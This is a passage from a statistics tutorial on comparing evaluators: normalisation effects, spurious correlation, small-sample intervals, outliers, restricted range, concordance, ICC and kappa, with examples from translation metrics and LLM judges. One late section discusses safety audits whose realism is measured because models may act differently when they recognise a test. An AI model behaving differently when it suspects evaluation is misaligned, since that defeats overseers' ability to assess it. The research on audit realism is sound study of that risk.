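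Ranks keep only the order. In the worked example, evaluator 1's means 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8 become ranks 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, with ties given their average rank. Evaluator 2's means become 1, 3.5, 2, 5 and 3.5. The correlation between the ranks is 0.53, compared with 0.91 between the means. Both evaluators scored method A far below the other four, and this gap contributed 160 of the 200 points in the numerator of r. Ranking reduces the gap to one place, so the evaluators' disagreements about the other four methods affect the correlation much more.

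Converting scores to ranks can also raise the correlation. For the lenient judge in the previous section, whose means followed a curve, r was 0.83 and the rank correlation was 1. Ranks are a sensible choice if only the order matters.

*Clipping* replaces every score beyond some limit with that limit. If we raise every method mean below the middle of the scale to the middle, A's means in the example change from 2 and 20 to 5 and 50, and r falls from 0.91 to 0.62. Clipping individual scores before averaging has a less predictable effect, because it changes the means of methods with many extreme outputs more than the rest.

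Win rates measure how often a method beats the others on the same item, regardless of the margin. In the two-item example above, counting each tie as half a win, the three methods win 12.5%, 75% and 62.5% of their comparisons. Method 2 comes first, as it did after min–max normalisation. Win rates also depend on which methods are compared. Without method 1, methods 2 and 3 would win one comparison each and tie at 50%.

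Rounding matters most when the methods' scores are close together. In Hossain and colleagues' test, rounding to whole numbers would give 19 of the 20 models the same score of 4.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image generators, reports a large effect from rounding human ratings. Four people rated how well each of 500 images matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper averaged the four ratings for each image, rounded the average to a whole number and correlated it with the benchmark's automatic score. This pooled correlation, with one point per image, was 0.222 with the rounded averages and 0.104 with the unrounded ones. Two rival benchmarks had correlations close to zero with or without rounding.

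Pramanik and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the result depends on how one combines the ratings. But rounding alone seems unlikely to double a correlation, because it moves each human score by at most half a point and would normally add a little noise, which lowers r. If the human averages had a standard deviation of 1 and the rounding errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors would have to correlate with the automatic scores at about 0.4 to raise r from 0.104 to 0.222. That is four times as strong as the correlation for the averages themselves. Some other difference between the two calculations may be responsible. The unrounded figure is more reliable because rounding only discards information.

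### Dividing by something both evaluators share

Normalising can also create a correlation between unrelated scores. Karl Pearson warned of this in 1897, calling it "spurious correlation". If you divide two of three unrelated quantities by the third, the two ratios will tend to rise and fall together, because an unusually large divisor makes both of them small.

*An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, a textbook by Udny Yule, derives its size. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the relative spreads of the three quantities, meaning each one's standard deviation divided by its average, with w₃ for the divisor. If the spreads are small, a ratio's percentage deviation from its average is roughly the numerator's percentage deviation minus the divisor's. The divisor's part is common to both ratios, so

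r ≈ w₃² / √[(w₁² + w₃²)(w₂² + w₃²)]

When all three spreads are equal, this is w²/(2w²), or 0.5. Yule's example uses measurements of three bones from human skeletons. Even if someone grouped the measurements at random, so that the three bones in each group were unrelated, dividing two of the measurements in each group by the third would probably give ratios with a correlation of about 0.5.

The same thing can happen when researchers divide scores by the length of the output. Suppose two evaluators count the errors in reports from several methods, and their average counts are unrelated across the methods. To be fair to methods that produce long reports, the researchers convert the counts to errors per 100 words. If the counts and the lengths all have a relative spread of 20%, the expected correlation between the error rates is about 0.5. If the spread of the lengths rises to 40%, the formula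 gives 0.8. The evaluators would seem to agree on which methods make the most errors, mainly because their counts were divided by the same word counts.

Dividing by length is sometimes the right choice. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* points out that if two ratios are unrelated, multiplying both by the same quantity produces a spurious correlation between the results. According to the book, the choice between ratios and original amounts depends on which of them the causes under study directly determine. A longer report has more places for errors, so errors per 100 words may well be the right measure of care, and raw counts would then correlate partly because both evaluators find more errors in longer reports. But evaluators don't add up an overall rating from 1 to 10 word by word, so there is rarely a good reason to divide it by length.

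Researchers can check how much of a correlation the divisor might explain. They shuffle one evaluator's raw scores among the methods, divide by the lengths again and compute r, then repeat this many times. If the shuffled scores typically give an r of 0.5, an observed 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement.

Dividing an evaluator's method means by their mean for one baseline method is harmless, because the divisor is the same for every method. Dividing by a baseline's score on each item reweights the items, as per-item min–max does. The spurious correlation arises when the baseline differs from method to method and both evaluators use the same one. For example, researchers might test several training techniques, each on a different model, and divide both evaluators' scores by the original model's benchmark score. Subtracting the benchmark score instead would not help. If it varied as much as each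 evaluator's scores and all three were unrelated, the differences would again correlate at 0.5.

### Choosing a normalisation

| Transformation | Effect on the across-method r | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift and positive multiplier for all of an evaluator's scores (scale length, min–max, z-scores) | None | Plotting; giving several judges or criteria equal weight before combining them |
| Subtracting each item's average | None if every method has every item | Removing item difficulty from a pooled correlation |
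| Dividing by each item's range or standard deviation | Can go either way, because it reweights items | Items with different marking scales |
| Standardising each rater | Can remove leniency, but also real differences between methods | Raters who scored a similar mix of methods and items |
| Standardising within each method | r becomes undefined | Computing the within-method correlation |
| Ranks and win rates | Can go either way, because they ignore the size of gaps | Decisions that depend only on order or on wins |
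| Rounding and clipping | Can go either way, because they discard information | Display, after computing r |
| Dividing both evaluators' scores by a shared quantity that varies by method | Can create a correlation between unrelated scores | Cases where the ratio itself is the quantity of interest |

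## How do the number and spread of methods affect the correlation?

Each method contributes only one point to the across-method correlation, so scoring more outputs makes the points more precise but doesn't add more points. A correlation over five methods has a sample size of five, and replacing one method can change it a lot.

### How uncertain r is with few methods

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If many studies each drew their methods at random from the same large population, about 95% of their intervals would contain the population's correlation. For high correlations the interval is lopsided, because r can't rise above 1 but can fall a long way. A transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher handles this by stretching the scale near 1:

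z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of methods. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and the last step is to convert both ends back to correlations.

In the worked example, r is 0.909 and n is 5, so z is 1.52 and the standard error is 1/√2, or 0.71. The interval for the correlation is 0.14 to 0.99, so the results from five methods are compatible with anything from almost no relation between the evaluators to a nearly perfect one. With the same r, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.98 for 10 methods, 0.78 to 0.96 for 20, and 0.84 to 0.95 for 50.

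The same calculation for some of the correlations in earlier sections gives:

| Comparison | Methods | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and native English speakers | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| *DeepResearch Bench*, LLM judge and experts | 4 | 0.995 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| *FindLink*, LLM judge and reviewers | 12 | 0.958 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Japanese school benchmark, science | 11 | 0.899 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
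| Japanese school benchmark, mathematics | 11 | 0.600 | 0.00 to 0.88 |

The Japanese benchmark's paper describes the correlation as strong in science and moderate in mathematics. But the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the data are only weak evidence that GPT-4o marks science better than mathematics. No interval can be calculated for the three models in *UniSAFE*, because n − 3 is zero.

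These intervals are rough because they assume that the methods are independent draws from a population in which both evaluators' mean scores follow a bell curve. Researchers usually pick well-known systems instead, and several may share an underlying model.

### Intervals that hold the methods fixed

Papers sometimes report much narrower intervals because they resample the ratings or the items but keep the same methods. Graham and Liu (2016), in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*, criticised WMT for this. In 2014, BLEU's correlation with human scores for Czech-to-English translation was 0.909 over five systems, the same r and n as in the worked example. WMT reported an interval of ± 0.054. For nine other metrics, the reported upper limit was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

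WMT computed its confidence intervals by resampling the human scores, so they reflected uncertainty about those scores and not about how a metric would do on other systems. Graham and Liu compared these intervals with Fisher's on 15 English-to-Czech systems from 2015. For a metric called DREEM, which had an r of 0.883, the lower limit of the interval was 0.006 below r under WMT's approach and 0.206 below r under Fisher's.

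*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can continue a picture book with a matching illustration, narration and spoken line. Across 32 system configurations, text scores and image scores correlated at r = 0.824. Resampling the benchmark's 900 story transitions gave an interval of 0.815 to 0.832, while Fisher's formula with 32 points gives 0.67 to 0.91. The narrower interval estimates how much r would vary if the same 32 configurations were tested on other stories. Hyeon and colleagues explain that it doesn't cover other systems.

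The effective sample is smaller than even 32, because the configurations use only 13 main models. Three of these models appear in four configurations each, with a different combination of image and speech generators each time. If the judge favours the writing of one of these three, that preference affects four points.

Graham and Liu suggested getting more data points by building hybrids of two translation systems, using the first system's translation for some sentences and the second's for the rest. They made 10,000 hybrids from 12 Spanish-to-English systems, and the intervals for differences between metrics became much narrower. For METEOR and the next-best metric, the interval went from −0.086 to 0.172 with the original systems to 0.028 to 0.032 with the hybrids. But the hybrids contain only translations by the same 12 systems, so they can't show how a metric would score a new system that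 makes different mistakes. I would trust the narrow intervals only for mixtures of those 12.

### Matching ranks by luck

With very few methods, two unrelated evaluators can easily rank them similarly by chance. *FigMirror* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic score for how well a program copies the visual style of a scientific figure. Five annotators made over 300 comparisons between the outputs of five methods. The rank correlation between the automatic score and the methods' human win rates was 0.90, but with only five methods, the p-value was 0.083.

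Five methods can be ranked in 120 different orders. A rank correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings match except for one swap between neighbours, which can happen in four ways. Adding the perfect match gives five orders, and including equally strong negative correlations gives ten, so the p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. Even a thousand more comparisons between the same five methods would not change the p-value unless they changed the ranking. Zhao and colleagues call their result "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems right.

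Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated evaluators have a one-in-six chance of ranking them identically. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three systems in each of two West African languages. For Fongbe, BLEU's ranking matched the human ranking, giving a rank correlation of 1.00. For Hausa, the two rankings differed by one swapped pair of systems, which reduced the correlation to 0.50. The paper warns that these figures describe whether the rankings match and are not evidence of a statistical relationship.

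### One weak method can produce the whole correlation

Leaving out one method at a time shows how much r depends on each. In the worked example, r is 0.94 without B or C, 0.93 without D or E, and exactly 0 without A. The evaluators agree that A is much worse than the rest, but their scores for the other four methods have no linear relation.

A formula shows how far away such a method has to be. Suppose the two evaluators' means are uncorrelated over all methods but one, and both evaluators put the remaining method d standard deviations below the average of the others (using the standard deviation of the others). With n methods in total,

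r = d² / (n + d²)

In the worked example, A is 7.07 standard deviations below the others for both evaluators, so r is 50/55, or 0.91. Adding methods lowers r only slowly. With 20 methods, one that is 10 standard deviations below the rest still gives an r of 0.83.

Mathur and colleagues found this problem in data from WMT's 2019 competition, where each system's human score was typically an average of 1,500 to 2,500 standardised ratings. The metric YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the source text, correlated at 0.92 with the human scores over 22 English-to-German systems. Two of the systems were much worse than the others. Without them, the correlation was −0.01, so the metric was no help with the other 20 systems.

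BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81 when the same two systems were left out. Including these outliers had also made the metrics look more alike. YiSi-1, which compares the translation with a human reference, was only slightly ahead of BLEU with all the systems (0.99), but well ahead without the two outliers (0.92).

To avoid choosing outliers by eye, Mathur and colleagues used a rule based on the *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

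1. Find the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Find each system's distance from that median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the MAD. The multiplier makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve.
3. Divide each system's distance from the median by the MAD, and remove the system if the result is above 2.5.

For evaluator 1 in the worked example, the median is 7 and the distances from it are 5, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The median distance is 1, so the MAD is 1.483. Method A's distance of 5 is 3.4 times the MAD, so the rule removes A. A's ordinary z-score is only −1.91, because A lowers the average and inflates the standard deviation. With five methods, no z-score can be further from zero than 2, so a z-score cutoff of 2.5 would never remove a method.

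The rule uses only the human scores. A system may also stand out because people rate it as average but the metric gives it a very high score. Removing that system would hide the metric's error.

Even so, the rule sometimes removes a metric's worst mistakes. This table gives correlations with human scores for several translation directions, before and after removing outliers:

| Direction | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
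|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |

For Gujarati–English, most metrics gave the outlier too high a score, so removing it raised their correlations. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a system that people rated poorly. Without that system, its correlation was 0.13. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the metric is uninformative, but would not learn that it can also badly overrate a poor system. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Researchers should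 give both figures and name the systems they removed.

### Similar methods lower the correlation

The correlation depends on how much the methods differ compared with how much the evaluators disagree about each one, and outliers are an extreme case of this effect. If researchers test only methods of similar quality, r falls even if the evaluators are as good as before, which statisticians call *restricted range*.

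Suppose the second evaluator's means lie around a straight line when plotted against the first evaluator's, with the same scatter everywhere along it. Let r be the correlation over a wide set of methods. In a narrower set, let u be the standard deviation of the first evaluator's means divided by what it was in the wide set. If we set the variance of the second evaluator's means to 1, the line accounts for r² of it and the scatter for 1 − r². In the narrower set, the line's part shrinks to r²u² and the scatter stays the same. The new correlation is therefore

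r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Starting from an r of 0.90, this gives:

| Spread of the methods compared with the original set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.97 |
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |

Cutting the spread to a quarter lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.46, even though neither evaluator has become noisier. If instead the methods' true quality varies only a quarter as much, and both evaluators are equally noisy, the correlation falls to 0.36.

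The formula can also help to distinguish the effect of restricted range from that of a useless evaluator. In the English–German data, the drops in correlation for BLEU and YiSi-1 match what the formula predicts if removing the two outliers cut the spread of the human scores to about a third of its original value. The drops for TER, chrF and ESIM imply a similar fraction, between 0.36 and 0.39. These five metrics may therefore be just as precise for the remaining 20 systems as for the full set. But if the spread fell to 0.35 of its original value, YiSi-2's correlation should have fallen from 0.92 to about 0.63, and it actually fell to −0.01. Restricted range can't explain a drop that large, so YiSi-2 probably did little more than identify the two worst systems.

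Correlation can swing sharply when it is computed over a few systems with nearly equal scores, so a low value among the best systems is easy to misread. In 2019, WMT's organisers computed r for smaller and smaller groups of top systems. In 7 of 18 translation directions it fell towards zero or below, which could mean that metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues checked this by moving a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best. With four German-to-English systems at a time, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth but at −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Larger windows gave steadier results, and there was no consistent trend with quality.

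Omni-StoryBench is a less extreme case. Twenty-four people rated outputs from the 32 configurations, and their overall averages correlated at 0.957 with those of a panel of LLM judges. The configurations fall into four tiers by type of system, and the people and the judges ranked the tiers in the same order. The people's averages were 7.84, 6.73, 5.14 and 4.61 out of 10, and the judges' were 7.83, 6.49, 5.76 and 4.90. Agreement was weaker at the top, where the two top-ten lists shared only seven or eight configurations. Hyeon and colleagues conclude that the judges are better suited to broad comparisons than to an exact ranking.

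The correlation between the judges and the human raters was lowest for speech, at 0.79. The raters gave a 7 or an 8 in 73% of their speech ratings, which left little variation for the judges' scores to match. This restricted range may not be the only reason, because the human raters also agreed with each other least about speech.

On the Japanese school benchmark, the correlation between human and GPT-4o scores is almost exactly zero in one subject, Japanese language. That subject had only four open-ended questions, and people gave 8 of the 11 models the same accuracy, 25%. Two models had 37.5% and one, Gemma, had 0%. GPT-4o marked all the answers of these three models wrong. The three models' contributions to r cancel out, and the other eight contribute nothing because they are exactly at the human average. Without Gemma, r is −0.50. The paper attributes the result partly to the narrow range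 and the small number of questions. Neither value is much evidence of how well GPT-4o judges Japanese answers.

A narrow range of scores on a metric's own scale is not in itself a reason to exclude the metric, because rescaling it doesn't change r. Its differences between systems do need to be large compared with its noise. The Hausa and Fongbe paper excluded the metric BERTScore from its correlations partly because its Fongbe scores covered only 0.832 to 0.884, while human scores ranged from 1.03 to 2.20.

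### Adding varied methods

Adding methods of widely varying quality can raise the correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) makes this point about search engines. Academic competitions often include dozens of systems with very different performance, while practitioners usually want to compare a few strong systems or variants of a single one. A judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores in such a competition even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

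Their own data show that added methods can also lower the correlation. They tested 14 ways of ordering search results. Seven used language models, and one, BM25, was a standard keyword-based method. The other six were artificial "oracles" that ordered results by human relevance labels, either perfectly or with deliberate errors. Balog and colleagues scored each method's top ten results twice, once with human relevance labels and once with labels from an LLM judge. Their published scores for 2019 search queries, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, give these Pearson correlations:

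| Methods included | Number | r |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that use language models | 7 | 0.93 |
| Oracles | 6 | 0.94 |
| Both groups | 13 | −0.29 |
| Both groups and BM25 | 14 | 0.29 |

Within each group, the judge's scores correlate well with the human labels. But the judge scored all seven language-model methods above every oracle, while the human labels put four of the six oracles above every language-model method, so combining the groups makes the correlation negative. Adding BM25, which both evaluators put last, makes it positive again. A paper could report any of these four figures as the judge's correlation with people, and a reader who saw only the 0.93 or the 0.94 would not learn about the judge's apparent bias.

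Including many weak systems doesn't always raise the correlation either. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports by generating questions that a good report should answer, compared its rankings with human-based ones over 59 systems. When it used only the 12 that the competing teams had marked as their highest priority, the rank correlation hardly changed for the full version of the evaluator and rose for all the simpler variants. The paper suggests that teams had submitted several nearly identical systems, which were hard for the simpler variants to distinguish. If so, the differences between systems were clearer in the smaller set.

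### Does a weak baseline belong in the test?

Which methods the test should include depends on what the evaluator will be used for. A company that wants an automatic alarm for updates that badly damage its translation system needs an evaluator that separates working systems from broken ones. Its test should include broken systems, preferably several that fail in different ways, because a single one provides only one example of what the evaluator must detect.

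If the company wants to choose among five strong systems, including a weak baseline mostly adds an easy comparison that raises r. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) reports a similar effect for individual outputs. Across about 56,000 outputs from ten systems, four automatic metrics had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 with a measure of whether the conversation succeeded, but within the two strongest systems the correlations were close to zero. The paper attributes the higher figures almost entirely to differences between systems, such as metrics correctly scoring a weak translation baseline below strong language models. Those metrics could help to reject the baseline, but they would be little help in finding the strong systems' failures.

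A weak baseline is still worth scoring in the second case, because an evaluator that rates it highly, as YiSi-2 did for English–Russian, has a serious flaw. Researchers can report that result separately and compute r over the strong methods alone. That r will often be low, with a wide interval. Adding the baseline would raise r without making the choice among the strong methods any safer. With only five strong methods, it may be more useful to check whether the evaluators agree on each pair of methods, which a later section covers.

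## Does a high correlation mean the evaluators give the same scores?

No, two evaluators can correlate highly and still give very different scores. In the worked example, which uses a scale from 0 to 1, evaluator 1 gives the five methods 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and evaluator 2 gives them 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation r between them is 0.91. Suppose a third evaluator gives every method half of evaluator 2's score: 0.1, 0.35, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35. Halving every score doesn't change r, so evaluator 3's correlation with evaluator 1 is also 0.91. But if a company uses only methods that score at least 0.5, four methods pass under evaluator 1 and none under evaluator 3.

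Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, gave a medical example of the same halving. Skinfold calipers pinch a fold of skin, so they measure two thicknesses of fat. If one clinic records the full reading and another records half of it, their figures correlate perfectly but can't be used interchangeably in a patient's file.

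### Lin's concordance coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient in 1989 that reaches 1 only if the two evaluators' scores are identical:

concordance = 2·s₁₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two evaluators' method means, s₁₂ is their covariance, and x̄ and ȳ are the evaluators' averages. For evaluators 1 and 3, the variances are 0.044 and 0.011, the covariance is 0.02, and the averages are 0.6 and 0.3. (These figures divide by n, as Lin did, and not by n − 1.) So

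concordance = 0.04 / (0.044 + 0.011 + 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.145 ≈ 0.28

The denominator, 0.145, is the average squared difference we would expect if the evaluators had these averages and variances but their scores were unrelated. The actual average squared difference is 0.105, which is 28% smaller.

Concordance also equals r times a second factor, as *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* sets out. This factor is 1 if the evaluators have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. For evaluators 1 and 3 it is 0.30, which again gives a concordance of 0.28 (0.91 × 0.30). Most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.91 comes from the difference in averages. Adding 0.3 to all of evaluator 3's scores would raise the concordance to 0.73, and the remaining gap comes from evaluator 3's narrower spread.

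### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman preferred to describe disagreement in the units of the scale. They take the difference between the two evaluators' scores for each generation method, then compute the average d and standard deviation s of these differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between the *limits of agreement*, d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s.

Evaluator 1's scores exceed evaluator 3's by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.137, so the limits of agreement are 0.03 and 0.57. For evaluators 1 and 2, the average difference is zero and the limits are −0.20 and 0.20. Whether a difference of 0.20 is acceptable depends on how the scores will be used, and Bland and Altman advise deciding in advance how large a difference would matter.

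Two sets of measurements can correlate strongly and still differ widely. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The readings correlated at 0.94, but the limits of agreement were about −80 and +76 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable for clinical purposes.

Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. For evaluators 1 and 3, the plot would show the difference growing from 0.1 for method A, the weakest, to 0.45 for method E. A single pair of limits describes such data poorly, so they first take logarithms of the scores, which turns differences into ratios. By this method, evaluator 1's scores are on average twice evaluator 3's, with limits of about 1.5 and 2.7 times.

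### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the method, an effect of the evaluator's leniency, and an error. It then asks what share of the variance comes from the methods. There are two main versions for evaluators who all score the same methods:

consistency ICC = method variance / (method variance + error variance)

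absolute-agreement ICC = method variance / (method variance + leniency variance + error variance)

For evaluators 1 and 3, the estimated variances are 0.0250 for methods, 0.0431 for leniency and 0.0094 for error. The consistency ICC is therefore 0.73 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.32. A constant difference in leniency does not affect the consistency ICC, but this ICC is still lower than r because a difference in spread counts as error.

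*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC when they differ, because a higher consistency ICC is a sign of systematic bias. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.73" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it measures absolute agreement or only consistency.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) to compare the average scores of six LLM judges with those of 12 people. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the two panels differed by an average of 10% of the scale, and the ICC was 0.91. For summaries, the average difference was also 10%, but the ICC was 0.58. The ICC depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the variation between items, and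 the summaries probably varied less in quality.

Li and colleagues also had each judge score the same material from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 10, then converted both sets of scores to a 0 to 1 scale. For answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the ICC between a judge's two sets averaged only 0.73. Some of that disagreement may come from randomness in the judges' output, but dividing by the length of the scale still doesn't guarantee the scores the judge would have given on another scale.

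### Cohen's kappa

If evaluators sort outputs into categories, such as pass and fail, researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the evaluators choose the same category, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each category. With the pass mark of 0.5, evaluators 1 and 3 agree on only one of the five methods, A, which both fail, so pₒ is 0.2. Evaluator 3 fails all five methods and evaluator 1 fails only A, so pₑ is also 0.2 and κ is 0.

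Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. For ordered categories, a weighted version penalises a near miss less than a large disagreement.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two evaluators check 100 outputs for a serious error and agree on 94. If each flags 50 outputs, κ is 0.88. If each flags only five, κ is 0.37. For this reason, Geijer and colleagues advise against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

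### The measures side by side

We can separate a constant difference in leniency from a difference in spread by adding a fourth evaluator, who gives every method 0.2 less than evaluator 2 does. The table compares evaluators 2, 4 and 3 with evaluator 1.

| Measure | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 4 (0.2 lower) | Evaluator 3 (half) | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Scatter around a straight line |
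| Consistency ICC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 | Scatter, different spreads |
| Lin's concordance | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 | Scatter, different spreads, different averages |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.32 | The same three |
| Limits of agreement | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.57 | Scatter and different spreads widen them; different averages shift them |
| Kappa at a pass mark of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | Scores on opposite sides of the pass mark |

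(The 0.93 is slightly above the consistency ICC because evaluators 1 and 2 have identical averages, while the formula allows for a small difference by chance.)

Unlike r, Lin's concordance and the ICC account for differences in the level and spread of evaluators' scores, but they still depend on which methods the researchers test. Without method A, the concordance between evaluators 1 and 2 falls from 0.91 to 0, and r also falls to 0. The limits of agreement only widen from ±0.20 to ±0.23, so they are better for comparing agreement across studies that use the same scale but different sets of methods.

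All of these measures need the original scores on a common scale, because z-scoring removes the differences in level they are meant to detect.

### Judges that passed on correlation and failed on kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers. Three people had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. A judge first had to reach a pooled r of at least 0.80 with the average human score, with one point per answer. Han and colleagues then averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three people. The judge failed if this average was more than one standard deviation below 0.80, the average kappa between pairs of people.

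Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation step, and 27 of those also passed the kappa step. The other nine, including GPT-4o (r = 0.82, kappa = 0.73), had a high enough correlation but too little agreement.

Han and colleagues rightly conclude that correlation alone is not enough for choosing a judge, but their data give this little support. The 27 judges that passed both steps were the 27 with the highest correlations. The lowest r among them was 0.826 and the highest among the nine that failed was 0.823, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without any kappas. The paper's example of a judge with an r of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45 is hypothetical, and none of the 54 judges resembles it, possibly because the judges and the people used the same three defined scores, which makes it harder for a judge to be consistently strict than on a scale from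 1 to 10.

### A higher correlation with a larger gap

A clearer real case is ReCITE, a benchmark in which language models read a research paper and map which things cause which. In Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, three LLM judges scored overlapping sets of these maps. The correlations are again between scores for single outputs. The limits of agreement in the last column are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

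| Pair of judges | Outputs | r | Average difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 | 959 | 0.820 | 0.004 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 595 | 0.895 | −0.122 | −0.30 to 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Flash | 463 | 0.782 | −0.116 | −0.38 to 0.15 |

The pair with the highest correlation also has the largest difference in average score. A gap of 0.12 is large on this benchmark, where the best and worst of ten models are only 0.24 apart on the main score. (The paper is inconsistent about which judge is more lenient: the caption of its table implies Gemini, while the text names DeepSeek v3.2.)

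Saklad and colleagues reasonably take the correlations as a sign that the judges rank outputs consistently even though their raw scores differ. But if one judge gave a model 0.50 and a different judge gave another model 0.45, those scores would not show which model did better.

### Ratings and win rates for the same transcripts

One judge's scores can also differ in level when it answers the same question in two formats. An example comes from safety audits, in which an AI system tests another model in a simulated situation. Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, so researchers want to know how realistic the transcripts look.

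Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared several methods of generating such transcripts on three measures:

- The *realism win rate* is how often an LLM judge, shown a test transcript and a real one, picks the test as the more realistic.
- In a separate step, a judge rated each transcript's realism from 0 to 10.
- Another judge checked how often the tested model mentioned that it might be in a test.

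All three measures favoured the same new method over the standard method. Its average win rate was 32.8%, compared with 4.6% for the standard one. This agreement doesn't establish how realistic the new method's transcripts were. The ratings clustered around a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently rated real transcripts as tests.

In a later experiment, Menon checked whether ratings and win rates indicate the same level of realism. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated ten synthetic and ten real transcripts one at a time, three times each. Menon then used the average ratings to predict the winner of every pair. No synthetic transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so the predicted win rate for synthetic transcripts was 0%. When the same judges compared the transcripts directly, the synthetic ones won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet and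 4.4% to 7% with Opus, depending on the scenario.

These figures already balance the order of the transcripts, which affected the win rates. Sonnet's win rate for synthetic transcripts was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second, and Opus's was 7 to 9 points higher. Random mistakes may explain part of the remaining gap. If a judge guesses in some pairs, its guesses pull the win rate towards 50%, whereas averaging three ratings removes some of the noise.

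Menon's experiment shows that a win rate from one format can't replace a win rate implied by the other. With Sonnet as the judge, synthetic transcripts pass as real either never or almost half the time, depending on the format. A high correlation across generation methods would not reveal this difference, because r would be the same if every win rate were 30 points higher. The experiment does not show that Kissane and colleagues' 32.8% is too high, because Menon used different transcripts and changed the wording of the judge's prompt.

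### When a difference in leniency is harmless

Correlation can be enough when researchers need only the order of the methods, which is often the case. Evaluator 4 scores every method 0.2 lower than evaluator 2, so both would choose the same one. Rejecting evaluator 4 for its lower concordance would be a mistake if the only question is which method to use. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for people who rate photographs, where differences in leniency may matter little for choosing the highest-rated faces but do matter for choosing all faces above a fixed score.

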